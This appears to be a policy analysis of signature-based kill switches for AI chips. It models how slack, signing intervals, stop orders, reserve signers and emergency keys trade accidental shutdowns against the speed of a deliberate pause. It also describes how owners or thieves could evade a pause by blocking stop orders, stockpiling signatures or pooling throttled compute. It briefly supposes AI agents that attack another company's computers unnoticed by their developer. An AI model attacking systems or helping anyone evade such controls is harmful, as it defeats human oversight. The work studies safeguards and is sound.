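A missing custodian or a cut cable doesn't stop chips if somebody fixes the problem before the chips' last permission runs out. Letting chips run for longer on each signature leaves more time for repairs, but it also slows a deliberate pause. A chip receives nothing whether a signature is late or the signers have withheld it, so it keeps running for the same length of time in both cases.

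### One timeline, two formulas

Suppose the signers issue a signature on day 0. It counts for V days, and the chips keep running for G days after it expires, so without another signature they stop on day V + G. The next signature is due on day T. If it is late, it still arrives in time as long as it comes before day V + G. The outage slack, A, is the gap between those two days:

A = V − T + G

In the Monday example, the signers sign every seven days, signatures are valid for ten and the grace period is two, so A = 10 − 7 + 2 = 5 days. If A is negative, the chips stop in every cycle even when the signers sign on time. For example, a five-day signature issued once a week with no grace period would leave the chips off for two days each week.

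The same timeline gives the pause delay. If the signers decide to pause d days after their last signature, the chips will stop on day V + G, which is the same as day A + T, so the delay is A + T − d. This ranges from about A, if they decide just before the next signature is due, to about A + T, if they decide just after signing. It averages A + T/2 if the decision comes at a random moment. In the Monday example, the delay is 5 to 12 days.

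Both ends of that range include A, so each day of tolerance for a late signature adds a day to the pause delay, whatever the validity or grace period. The table gives examples in days.

| Interval (T) | Validity (V) | Grace (G) | Slack (A) | Pause delay | Average delay | Signings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0–7 | 3.5 | 52 |
| 7 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7–14 | 10.5 | 52 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7–8 | 7.5 | 365 |
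| 30 | 37 | 0 | 7 | 7–37 | 22 | 12 |

A shorter signing interval cuts the longest delay without reducing the slack. With a week of slack, changing from monthly to weekly signing cuts the longest delay from 37 days to 14, and changing from weekly to daily cuts it to 8. But daily signing gives people seven times as many chances as weekly signing to enter a wrong date or miss a meeting. It would not necessarily cause seven times as many stops, because signing more often doesn't make a flood or fire more likely.

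Validity and grace are interchangeable in the formulas, but different people control them. The manufacturer would probably build the grace period into the chip, whereas the signers could set the validity in each message. If the signers became more worried about AI, they could switch from 14-day to eight-day signatures, accepting a higher risk of accidental stops in return for a faster pause. The change would take effect with the next weekly signature, since the previous one would by then have only a week left.

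A chip could also run with restrictions during the grace period. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions that a chip whose licence has run out might operate at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. At a tenth of normal speed, a chip would do only three days' worth of normal computing in a 30-day grace period.

With Petrie's security blocks, an owner could lengthen the delay by running the chips more slowly, but they would do no more work in total. If the chips' renewals were spread evenly over the interval, the first chips would stop A days after the authorizer's decision and the last after A + T days.

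### How many accidental stops per year?

Some illustrative numbers show how much slack is worth having. Assume 52 signings a year, each with a 1% chance of failing, and repairs that take three days on average. Assume also that repair times follow an exponential distribution, in which short repairs are common and long ones increasingly rare. The chance that a repair takes longer than A days is then e^(−A/3), and the expected number of worldwide stops per year is

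52 × 0.01 × e^(−A/3)

With no slack, every failure stops the chips, which gives 0.52 stops a year. With seven days of slack, only about 9.7% of repairs take longer than that, which gives 0.05 stops a year. The last column of the table adds a 1% yearly chance of an institutional failure that lasts for months, such as a boycott or an unfilled post.

| Slack (days) | Pause delay with weekly signing (days) | Stops per year from failed signings | Stops per year including institutional failures |
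|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–7 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 7–14 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 14–21 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 30–37 | 0.00002 | 0.01 |

All these inputs are guesses. The 1% is the chance that the weekly signing as a whole fails. If all three signers had to sign and each independently had a 1% chance of failing, signings would fail about three times as often.

On these assumptions, a week of slack reduces stops from failed signings about tenfold, as much as making the signers ten times more reliable would. If repairs averaged six days instead of three, the same reduction would require 14 days of slack. Nobody has data on how long repairs would take, because no such signers exist.

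The figure for 30 days of slack implies one accidental stop in more than 40,000 years, which is not credible. The exponential distribution makes very long repairs almost impossible, but real organizations sometimes fail for months. With such failures included, the total does not fall below about 0.01 stops per year, or one per century. Increasing the slack from 14 to 30 days would reduce the total only from 0.015 to 0.01, and it would delay every deliberate pause by 16 days.

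The cost of idle equipment leads to a similar conclusion. Under the exponential assumption, a repair that outlasts the slack takes another three days on average, so each stop from a failed signing lasts about three days. At the earlier estimate of $450–870 million a day, a scheme without slack would waste $0.7–1.4 billion a year on average. One week of slack would reduce this to $70–130 million, and a second week to $7–13 million. A three-month institutional failure with a 1% chance each year would cost about $400–780 million a year on average, and a week or two of slack would hardly reduce that. After the first week, the signers would therefore gain more from secure budgets and reliable appointments than from more slack.

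### How long real failures lasted

The failures in earlier sections lasted from hours to years. For each one, the table lists the smallest of the four slacks above that would have covered a delay that long.

| Failure | Duration | Smallest sufficient slack |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's network outage (2021) | About 5.5 hours | 7 days |
| IANA's jammed safe (2020) | 3 days 4 hours | 7 days |
| Chromecast's expired certificate (2025) | 11 days | 14 days |
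| Loss of finality on Ethereum's Holesky test network (2025) | About 14 days | 30 days, or just possibly 14 |
| Vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body (since 2019) | About seven years | None |
| The cryptologists' lost election key (2025) | Permanent | None |

These cases include only documented failures, so they don't show how often failures of each length occur. They suggest that engineers usually repair technical faults within two weeks, and that political failures can last longer than any slack that would still allow a fast enough pause. Slack helps only if the chip keeps running on its old permission during the repair. A forgotten expiry date in the chip's firmware, like the one in Ericsson's software, could stop the chip on that date however much slack it had.

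### Signing in advance

Signers can also protect themselves by pre-signing, which means making the signatures for several future periods at one ceremony. The DNS root already does this. ICANN typically prepares the root's keys one quarter ahead (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Each quarter has nine slots of about ten days (CircleID, 2023, *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*), so one ceremony can supply signatures for nine successive periods.

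In 2020 ICANN had to extend this. It had scheduled a ceremony for 23 April in Virginia, but the pandemic was keeping the card holders at home. If nobody held a ceremony, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting the root's answers in July. On 16 April, according to ICANN (2020), the board approved four options in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Choose another date and use only people based in the United States.
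3. Hold it in California with staff from the Los Angeles area, if the second option could not go ahead by 8 May.
4. Stop signing the root and ask operators all over the world to switch off their checks, if there had been no ceremony by 19 June.

ICANN chose the third option. Seven people took part in person, and the card holders followed remotely. Four card holders had sent in the physical keys to their deposit boxes in tamper-evident bags, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*. The ceremony took place on the original date. It produced signatures for three calendar quarters, through March 2021 (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that signing for nine months instead of three meant no other ceremony was needed that year.

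ICANN had 69 days between the planned ceremony and 1 July, enough time to try one plan after another. A weekly signer with no slack would have had to improvise within days. But that much slack would make a pause too slow to be useful. With quarterly signing and 69 days of slack, a decision to stop would take effect after 10 to 23 weeks.

How much pre-signing slows a pause depends on who holds the signatures. If the chip signers made 39 weekly signatures at one ceremony and published them all, operators could store them and load one each week. The signers then could not stop the chips for up to nine months without revoking the keys or sending a stop order. Stockpiled firmware licences raise the same problem. Petrie suggests choosing the number of licences per chip so that owners have little paperwork but the regulator can still halt the chips in an emergency. His sample licence lasts a little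 under seven days, so each extra licence an owner holds delays a pause by almost a week.

ICANN stored its extra signatures and passed each batch to Verisign on the normal schedule. Pavez (2020), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced on 16 November, almost seven months after the ceremony, that ICANN had sent the last batch.

If chip signers held back their stock of signatures in the same way, the pause delay would still run from the last signature released. But whoever kept the stock would gain much of the power to pause. A custodian who stopped releasing signatures could halt the chips without consulting the signers, although the signers could restart them with a new ceremony. It would be harder to stop a custodian who kept releasing signatures after the signers had decided on a pause, because the signers would have to recover the stock and prove that nobody had kept a copy, which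 is practically impossible. This risk hardly mattered for ICANN, since nobody wants the root's signatures to stop.

Each body could keep its own stock of signatures, so that no outsider gained power. Control would still pass from the officials who vote on a pause to the staff who look after the stored signatures. But the stock would let the chips survive some failures that ordinary slack would not cover. If a signer permanently lost its key with nine months of signatures stored, it would have nine months to get chips to accept a new key.

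However, signatures made in advance can't include new information. A notice revoking a stolen key would need a new signing ceremony, and the chips would need a rule giving the newer message priority over those signed in advance.

Pre-signing also makes a short interval more practical. Custodians could meet once a quarter to sign a permission for each day, valid for eight days, and staff could publish one every morning. A pause would then take seven to eight days to take effect, and custodians wouldn't have to meet daily. Publication could still fail on any day of the year, but staff can usually restore a file to a website much faster than they can reassemble the key holders.

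### Permissions that expire in other systems

Computer scientists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) considers a network in which workstations keep temporary copies of files from a central server. If the server changes a file, the old copies become wrong. To prevent this, the server grants each workstation a lease, a promise not to change the file for a fixed time, such as ten seconds, without the workstation's approval. Before changing a file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. Those it can reach can approve at once. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease expires.

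A longer lease means fewer renewals but a longer wait when a machine is unreachable. Gray and Cheriton used measurements from a working system to estimate the best length. For files that only one workstation used, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies correct to 10% of the level with a check at every use. Total server traffic was 4.5% above the level with leases that never expired. Longer leases could therefore save very little, much as slack beyond two weeks prevents few additional chip stops.

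In their formulas, the holder's usable time is the lease minus the time the message takes to arrive and an allowance for clocks that disagree. Both deductions also apply to chips. If a courier brings signatures to an isolated site two days after publication, a site with five days of slack has only three left. If its clocks are also a day fast, it has two. Slow clocks give the site more time and so delay a pause. The main difference is that a workstation whose lease expires only has to ask the server again, whereas an AI chip stops working.

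Web certificates, which prove to a browser that it has reached the right website, have been moving towards shorter lives. If a site's key is stolen, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it, but the browser has to learn of the revocation, and that often fails. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), adopted by certificate companies and browser makers, calls enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison. This is close to Petrie's argument for gates that stop by default. The ballot passed without a vote against, although five certificate companies abstained. It lowers the maximum life of a certificate in steps, which Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out:

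| Certificates issued from | Maximum validity |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A site that renewed a 47-day certificate every 30 days would have 17 days of slack, and a thief could use a stolen certificate for at most 47 days. The forum accepts more frequent renewals partly because it expects them to encourage automation. It also spread the change over three years so that it could alter the plan if problems appeared. Chip signers could do the same by starting with signatures valid for a month or more and shortening that period once they had a record of signing on time. But websites renew their certificates on different days, so a missed renewal usually affects one site, while a missed global signature affects all the chips.

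Nvidia already sells a product in which permission to use a GPU expires. Its virtual GPU software lets virtual machines use a graphics processor, and each machine borrows a licence from a server over the network when it starts. An administrator can set the borrowing period from ten minutes to seven days, and the default is one day (Luk, 2021). A machine without a licence slows down in stages, beginning 20 minutes after it starts, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. After 24 hours, it can display only three frames a second, and its programs can no longer use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs.

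Long borrowing periods also cause a problem. If a machine loses power without shutting down properly, its licence can stay checked out for seven days, and a server with many such machines can run out of licences. NVIDIA (2025) advises administrators to shorten the period if this happens. The product protects Nvidia's revenue and is enforced by software, so it offers little evidence about whether a gate could withstand a determined owner. But some customers already run GPUs on permissions that last a day. Unlike the owner of a gated chip, they can choose a longer period if a day proves too short.

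### Stopping reachable chips at once

Gray and Cheriton's server can ask the machines it can reach instead of waiting for every lease to run out. Chip signers could similarly send a stop order. Chips that received it would halt within minutes, however long their permissions had left, and the others would stop when their permissions expired. With weekly signatures valid for 14 days, the signers could pause cooperative sites almost immediately and all other sites after seven to 14 days.

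A stop order cannot replace expiry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure devices that can enforce licence rules on chips, calls an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch because an owner can block a stop signal. The owners most determined to continue would stop only when their licences expired. But if 95% of the world's AI computing power were gated and 95% of that obeyed the order, about 90% of the world's total would stop at once, the lower end of Buterin's target.

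The order also creates a new kind of accident. Somebody could send a real order during a drill, or a thief could sign one. Slack wouldn't protect against either, because the order is meant to override it. A 1% chance of a false order each year would raise the total in the earlier table for 14 days of slack from 0.015 to 0.025 stops a year. The stops caused by false orders would also come without warning.

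Under a 3-of-3 rule, any signer can stop the chips by refusing to sign, but only after the usual delay. If one signature were also enough for a stop order, a thief with a single key could halt the world's gated chips in minutes. Requiring all three signatures would make a false order much less likely, but the signers would then have to agree on any fast pause.

Signers would probably want separate keys for stop orders. An emergency key has to be available at any hour, so it cannot be kept in a safe that opens once a week, which makes it easier to steal. If that key could only stop chips, a thief could not use it to keep them running through a pause.

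A stop order should also be easy to undo. It could cancel every permission issued so far and let the chips restart with the next new signature. The signers could then correct a mistake as soon as they could hold a signing ceremony, and in a genuine pause they would not hold one. The chip would have to record the order in protected memory so that its owner couldn't restart it and reload the old permission. The order would also need a number or date so that nobody could save a copy and use it to stop the chips again years later.

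### How fast does a pause need to be?

How much delay is acceptable depends on what the pause is for. *d/acc* gives two uses. One is to slow the arrival of very powerful AI after warning signs, by cutting computing power for one to two years. The other is a "fast-paced battle" between people and a runaway superintelligent AI, in which Buterin thinks a 10- to 100-fold cut in computing power could decide the outcome. His weekly signature suits the first use much better, because even with no grace period it has only a one-in-seven chance of stopping the chips within a day of the decision.

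An emergency much slower than Buterin's battle could still end before a weekly signing requirement stopped the chips. Suppose AI agents running on these chips attack another company's computers for three days, and their developer discovers a week after the attack ends that its own agents were responsible.

If the signers decided on a pause the day the attack was discovered, a weekly scheme with no grace period would stop the chips within seven days, and one with a week's grace period would take seven to 14 days. Neither could interrupt an attack that had already ended. Discovery came ten days after the attack began, which is longer than the maximum delay with no grace period, so in this example detecting the attack faster would help more than stopping the chips faster.

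A gate could be fast enough for an attack of this length if somebody noticed the attack on the first day. Daily signatures with one day of slack would stop the chips one to two days after a decision. But with the same 1% failure rate and three-day repairs, there would be about 2.6 accidental stops a year. That is a lot of accidental stops when the company running the agents can shut them down itself. If the company refused or had lost control of them, a stop order would be faster than waiting for signatures to expire, at least for chips that could still receive it.

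A 14-day delay matters much less for a pause of one to two years, because it is only about 4% of one year and 2% of two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the leading AI models grew 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years. That implies a doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, the largest training run would grow by about 6% during the delay.

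This average does not show the worst case, in which a developer is already close to finishing a dangerous model. If a training run takes 100 days, a 14-day delay is long enough to complete the last 14% of it. Signers who feared this would need to act two weeks earlier or persuade the developer's government to close the site. A stop order would help only if the developer did not block it.

For Buterin's slower purpose, a weekly signature valid for two weeks seems reasonable. On the illustrative figures, there would be about one accidental stop every 17 years, counting those caused by institutional failures, and a deliberate pause would begin within 14 days. A third week of validity would reduce accidental stops to about one every 67 years and raise the longest delay to 21 days. The better choice depends on how much warning the signers expect and how long they need to decide. If three international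 bodies take a month to agree that AI has become dangerous, an extra week before the chips stop is a modest addition to the total delay.

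## Which safeguards prevent a global stop, and what do they cost?

A week of slack allows time for most repairs, but it wouldn't outlast a boycott by signers or a signer's post that stays empty for months. In either case, chips would need a way to keep working without their usual signers, which could also keep them running through a deliberate pause.

Military planners face a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which American leaders wanted to be available at all times, even after a surprise attack, but never to go off by accident or without proper authority. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers call this the "always-never dilemma" because many measures that serve one demand put the other at risk. A signature gate has to stop the chips whenever the signers decide on a pause, and at no other time. Its default is more dangerous than a missile's,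 though, because a gated chip stops if it receives no signature, whereas a missile stays in its silo if its crew receives no order.

### Somebody else who can sign

Reserve signers would be a second group of bodies whose public keys the manufacturers also built into the chips. A chip would accept their signatures only if it had gone, say, ten days without a regular one. If regular signatures were valid for 14 days, the reserve group would have four days to act before any chip stopped. It would then sign every week until the regular signers returned.

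A reserve group of signers protects against almost anything that stops the regular signers from signing, including deadlock, bankruptcy and lost keys, unless the same cause also stops the reserve group. It doesn't help if signatures can't reach the chips or if a bug makes the chips reject them.

The nuclear counterpart is pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as when an attack has cut them off from Washington. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior American commanders had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack, and the president can take back control once contact returns. But a commander who may have to act alone needs everything that a valid launch order requires, so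 he could also make an unauthorized order look genuine. Reserve signers could likewise use their keys without authorization to break a pause.

The signers' agreement could forbid the reserve group from acting once the regular signers had published a signed refusal. Chips could not reliably enforce this, because an owner could keep the refusal from reaching them. A pause would therefore need enough refusals in both groups. On the earlier assumption that each signer has a 50% chance of being willing to refuse, a 3-of-3 rule allows a pause 88% of the time. Adding three reserve signers who must also sign unanimously lowers the chance to 77%. If any one reserve signer could keep the chips running alone, the chance would fall to 11%.

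The length of silence required before reserve signers can act also matters. In an essay on nuclear command systems, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability if they delegate the use of weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis. If reserve signers could act after ten days, they could cancel a pause before it stopped any chips. If they had to wait 30 days, every pause would last at least 16 days, but so would every accidental stop that only they could end.

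An emergency key would belong to a separate group with no other part in the scheme, such as retired judges or engineers. Its holders could act without waiting for the regular signers to be silent for a set period. If the regular signers published a message that chips could not use, the holders could issue a working one within hours. The key would also cover every failure that reserve signers cover, for as long as chips accepted it.

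But anyone who stole the key, or put enough pressure on its holders, could keep chips running through a pause. Manufacturers could limit the damage by making each chip accept the key only three times, for 30 days each, and record each use in a fuse. Misuse could then delay a pause by at most 90 days, a quarter of a one-year pause. But the key also couldn't keep chips running through a vacancy that lasted for years.

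### Chips that don't stop completely

Designers could instead let chips keep running after their permission expires unless the chips have received a stop order. A missing signature would then not stop any chip, even if every signer had lost its key. The chips would still stop if somebody sent a stop order by mistake or if the gate broke.

With this safeguard, an owner could keep chips running by blocking the order to stop, the weakness that led Petrie to make chips stop by default. The weekly signature would no longer affect how a chip behaves.

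A compromise would be to stop the chips when their permission expires but let them restart 30 days after the last signature, unless they have received a stop order. If each signature lasted two weeks, an accident would stop the chips for at most 16 days. But an owner who blocked the stop order during a deliberate pause could also restart their chips after 16 days.

Another option is to slow the chips instead of stopping them. If 95% of the world's AI computing power were gated and those chips ran at 5% of normal speed, just under 10% of the total would remain, including the ungated chips. That would barely meet Buterin's target of a 90–99% cut. Hospitals and banks could keep some services running if operators gave them priority. A slowdown would help in any accident that leaves the chips able to compute, though users would still lose nearly all of their capacity.

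The weakness is that owners could concentrate their remaining computing power on one task. A company that had been using a twentieth of its chips for a dangerous training run could move the run to all of them and continue at roughly the old pace, if its software could use that many. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that give each chip a fixed number of operations. Expired chips could get a small monthly allowance of this kind, which would let a hospital run an urgent task at full speed, but an owner could also pool the allowances for a dangerous training run.

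Restricting communication between chips might be a better way to separate training from ordinary services. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* describes a RAND proposal called "fixed set", under which a chip can communicate only with preauthorized chips, or only below a maximum rate. Castro considers it much less controversial than licensing. If chips with expired licenses fell back to small fixed groups, they could still run models that fit on a few chips, but they could not easily train a very large model together. Services that need larger groups would stop.

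Slowing the chips gradually would also protect the grid from a sudden loss of load. If the chips on the Eastern Interconnection took an hour to shed the 4 GW estimated earlier, demand would fall by about 67 MW a minute.

Staggered expiry spreads the stop over a week. Sites could be divided into seven groups, with the first group's permissions expiring on Sunday, the next group's on Monday and so on. Demand on the Eastern Interconnection would then drop by about 570 MW on the first day, and the first group's halt would alert operators at the other sites.

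For short overruns, staggering expiry dates is less useful than giving every chip extra time. If a signature came three days after the first group's expiry, that group would lose three days, the second group two and the third group one, an average of 0.86 days across all the chips. The stagger would delay a pause by three days on average. Giving every chip three extra days would delay a pause by the same amount, but would have prevented this stop entirely. The last group in the stagger would also keep running for six days after the first, so owners would want to be in it. Rotating the order every week, by a published rule, would prevent anyone from buying a permanent place there.

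### Exemptions and drills

A hospital's chips could keep running if they accepted a different signature or had no gate. But a chip that can analyse scans can also help to train a model, and governments would probably call their military systems critical too. Buterin designed the global signature to prevent anyone from choosing which chips keep running, so exemptions would undo its main advantage.

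They would also use up the margin in his target, which allows 10% of the world's computing power to keep running. If 95% is gated, the ungated chips already take up half of that margin. Exempting 5% of the gated chips would take up almost all of the other half, and letting the remaining gated chips run at 5% speed would bring the total to about 14%.

It would be simpler to keep critical services off gated chips, or to have a fallback ready. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that shutting down a system may require handing over critical tasks, such as driving, to specialized systems that reduce the risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting important non-AI computing in the same data centre as AI chips, because unplugging the building would stop both. A hospital that followed this advice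 would pay for older or less powerful hardware and might get worse analysis, but the signers would not have to exempt anyone.

Drills show what will break when a signature is missed, although they don't prevent the miss. Signers could first stop only volunteer sites, then whole grid regions, and eventually all the chips for an announced hour each year. That hour would cost $19–36 million by the earlier estimate for idle equipment, plus customers' losses. Operators could also practise restarting in the order and at the rate agreed with grid operators.

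A drill would barely weaken the power to pause chips, and might strengthen it by proving that the gate works. But somebody could send a real stop order by mistake, and *The Singapore Consensus* lists human error among the problems that emergency mechanisms need to be checked against. An announced one-hour drill would also test less than a surprise stop lasting a week, because staff would be at their desks and backup systems would not run out of fuel.

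Signers could add drills at any time, but most of the other safeguards have to be built into the chip before it leaves the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become sufficiently widespread. A safeguard left out of the first gated chips could therefore be missing for most of a decade.

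| Safeguard | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered | Cost to a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve signers | Deadlock, lack of money, lost keys | Delivery failures, chip bugs, causes shared by both groups | Reserve signers must refuse too |
| Emergency key | The same, plus unusable messages | Delivery failures, chip bugs, very long vacancies | Holders or a thief can delay it |
| Run unless stopped | Any missing signature | False stop orders, broken gates | Owners can block the order |
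| Reduced speed | Total loss of service | Loss of most capacity, broken gates | Owners can pool what remains |
| Staggered expiry | Sudden loss of load, lack of warning | Long silences, lost keys | The last chips stop days later |
| Exemptions | Harm to chosen services | Harm to everyone else | Exempt chips can do forbidden work |
| Drills | Poor preparation, slow restarts | The missed signature itself | Very little |

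### Sixty days of silence

Suppose signatures are issued weekly and each is valid for 14 days. All three signers sign on day 0 and then, by accident, issue no more signatures until day 60.

Under a strict rule, every gated chip stops on day 14 and stays off for 46 days. Leaving the equipment idle would cost $21–40 billion at the earlier daily estimate, not counting customers' losses.

If reserve signers may act after ten days, no chip stops. They sign on day 10 and then weekly, eight times in all before the regular signers return. If they took until day 21 to agree, the chips would be off for a week, costing $3.2–6.1 billion. Under a run-unless-stopped rule, the chips keep working throughout without anyone having to act.

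Now suppose the signers deliberately withhold the signature due on day 7 and publish a stop order the same day. Chips with 95% of the gated computing power receive the order and halt that day, but the owners of the other 5% block it.

| Rule | Accidental silence | Deliberate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All chips stop from day 14 to day 60 | 95% stop on day 7, the rest on day 14 |
| Reserve signers | No chips stop if the reserve group signs in time | 95% stop on day 7, the rest on day 14 unless the reserve group signs |
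| Run unless stopped | No chips stop | 95% stop on day 7, the rest never stop |

The previous section suggested that a stop order could cancel all existing permissions and let the chips restart with the next valid signature. If a reserve signature counted as valid, the reserve group could restart every chip in the world on day 17, ten days after the order, or sooner. The stop order should therefore also make chips reject reserve signatures until the regular signers sign again. This would protect the pause on 95% of the gated computing power, but on the rest the pause would depend on the reserve signers' restraint.

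On Epoch AI's figures, five per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 corresponds to between 1,050 and 1,250 MW of computing equipment, slightly more than the largest AI data centre Epoch tracked in November 2026. If those chips were in one place, they could probably continue a very large training run. They would also belong to the owners who had chosen to defy the pause.

A site that big would be hard to hide, and its government could cut off the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could confirm the cutoff from the site's power draw, what they know of its backup generators and perhaps thermal imaging. The strict rule, like gating in general, would matter most if chips were hidden or a government refused to stop.

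The choice depends on what that extra reach is worth. If a 60-day accidental silence had a 1% chance each year, the strict rule would cost an average of $210–400 million a year in idle equipment. If customers lost ten times as much as the equipment's owners, their losses would add over $2 billion a year. Under the run-unless-stopped rule, a pause would still achieve the roughly 90% cut calculated in the previous section. That could be enough to slow AI development generally, but it would not be enough if the signers feared one particular developer and that developer was among the 5%.

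### "Always a bad idea"

Nvidia would have to build many of the gated chips, and it opposes the approach. In its post against kill switches, Nvidia calls hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea". It argues that such a control would attract hackers and hostile governments, and that the user could not remove it. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company prefers "defense in depth", which uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut a system down.

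NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a back door for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA says the back door undermined users' confidence. Part of NVIDIA's objection is to secret controls, and that part wouldn't apply to a publicly announced signature gate. The company also has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions. But its point about single points of failure applies to public gates too.

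Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, worries more about who could shut the chips down. He was responding to proposals by RAND and the Center for a New American Security to let the US government or a chipmaker refuse to renew a chip's licence. He argues that foreign customers would fear that the United States could shut down their computers, and that American officials would be outraged if another country tried the same. Those officials already worry about Chinese control of connected cars and port cranes. He also expects the mechanisms to raise the price of American chips and send customers to foreign competitors.

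Later events gave some support to this concern about trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, another think tank. CSIS warns that built-in controls could help foreign chipmakers present themselves as neutral.

Designers of these schemes have answers to several of the objections, including the one based on NVIDIA's list of everyday uses for its processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for those chips need not affect scanners or game consoles. This is a good answer about the number of devices but a weaker one about the number of people affected, because one data-centre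 chip can serve many users.

To avoid single points of failure, Petrie proposes having several independent parties authorize the chips, keeping backup keys in different parts of the world and putting thousands of security blocks on each chip. Ansari contrasts these blocks with a competing design that puts enforcement in one "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor is easier to protect physically, but he calls it a single point of failure.

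Only the dispersed backups clearly help prevent accidental stops. Extra blocks and a 3-of-3 rule make such stops more likely, as calculated earlier. Lowering the threshold m makes a pause harder to bring about, because n − m + 1 of the n signers must refuse.

A global signature from several international bodies would answer much of Castro's objection. No government could switch off a rival's chips while keeping its own running, though a government with enough influence over a signer could still threaten to stop everyone's chips. The effect on competition would depend on whether all major manufacturers took part. If one country's manufacturers stayed out, customers who feared an accidental stop would have a reason to buy from them.

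None of these replies addresses a political deadlock inside a signing body, a mistake in the message that all the signers approve, or a bug shared by every chip of the same design. These failures are among the most likely to stop chips around the world at once.

### When people stop tolerating the lock

People who depend on a locked system may disable the lock if they fear delay more than misuse. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), former launch officer Bruce Blair alleged that the US Air Force did this with its Minuteman nuclear missiles. President Kennedy had ordered extra safeguards against unauthorized launches in 1962, but Blair said the Air Force set the unlock code to eight zeros because it cared more about launching in time than about preventing an unintended launch.

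The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with a page from the technical manual in force in June 1973, which said the code switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions". He added that the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the year the command began sending crews the unlock code as part of the launch order. According to that history, the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that a crew could not launch by itself while one member slept.

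These documents support Blair's claim that before 1977 crews had everything they needed to launch. They do not show why anyone chose zeros, so the claim about motive depends on his account. The codes now come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

If Blair was right, the lock stayed in place for about 15 years but gave no protection. A signature gate could also become ineffective. After several accidental stops, governments might tell the signers to publish a year of signatures in advance, or give copies of the emergency key to every large operator. The chips would still check signatures, but nobody could rely on the gate to pause them.

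Internet operators have a more recent and less disputed record of bypassing a security check to restore service. On 5 May 2026, at about 19:30 UTC, DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, began publishing faulty signatures during a routine key replacement. Resolvers that checked signatures had to reject them. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) explains that Cloudflare's public resolver could still answer many queries from expired records it had stored, much like a grace period. But failures kept rising for nearly three hours as more records expired.

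At 22:17 Cloudflare set its resolver to treat .de as unsigned. Neuteboom and colleagues write that resolver operators across the internet independently made similar exceptions within an hour. Cloudflare knew that this exposed .de names to real attacks. Somebody wrote in its internal discussion that no user at that moment "would prefer a SERVFAIL [the error message] over an unvalidated response". Two months later Cloudflare also suspended signature checking for Albania's .AL domain.

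This was probably the right decision for the DNS, since nobody wanted the outage and the registry was already fixing the fault. But the company justified it by saying that the failure was widespread, publicly confirmed and equally bad for every resolver that checked signatures. A deliberate worldwide pause would also be widespread, public and the same for everyone with gated chips, so operators who had learned to bypass a failed check under those conditions could easily make the same case during a pause.

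Chip owners could not bypass the gate as easily as Cloudflare bypassed its check. They would have to persuade a manufacturer or a government to do it for them, and each accidental stop would strengthen their case. Suppose each stop has a 10% chance of leading to a permanent override. With no slack, the earlier table gives 0.53 stops a year, counting institutional failures, and the gate would have about a 59% chance of lasting ten years without an override. A week of slack would reduce the stops to 0.06 a year and raise that chance to 94%. The extra week would use up at most 2% of a pause lasting one to two years.

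On these figures, anyone who wants a pause to work should accept the slower gate. The 10% is a guess, but the conclusion holds unless stops almost never lead to overrides or the signers expect an emergency in which a week would decide the outcome.

The same reasoning supports agreeing on a limited override in advance. Cloudflare's resolver had no tool for such exceptions, so staff used an existing rule for overriding answers. A chipmaker under pressure might improvise by signing firmware that removed the gate, and owners who wanted to ignore a later pause could keep that firmware. An emergency key that works three times, for 30 days each, would also weaken a pause, but only by a known amount.
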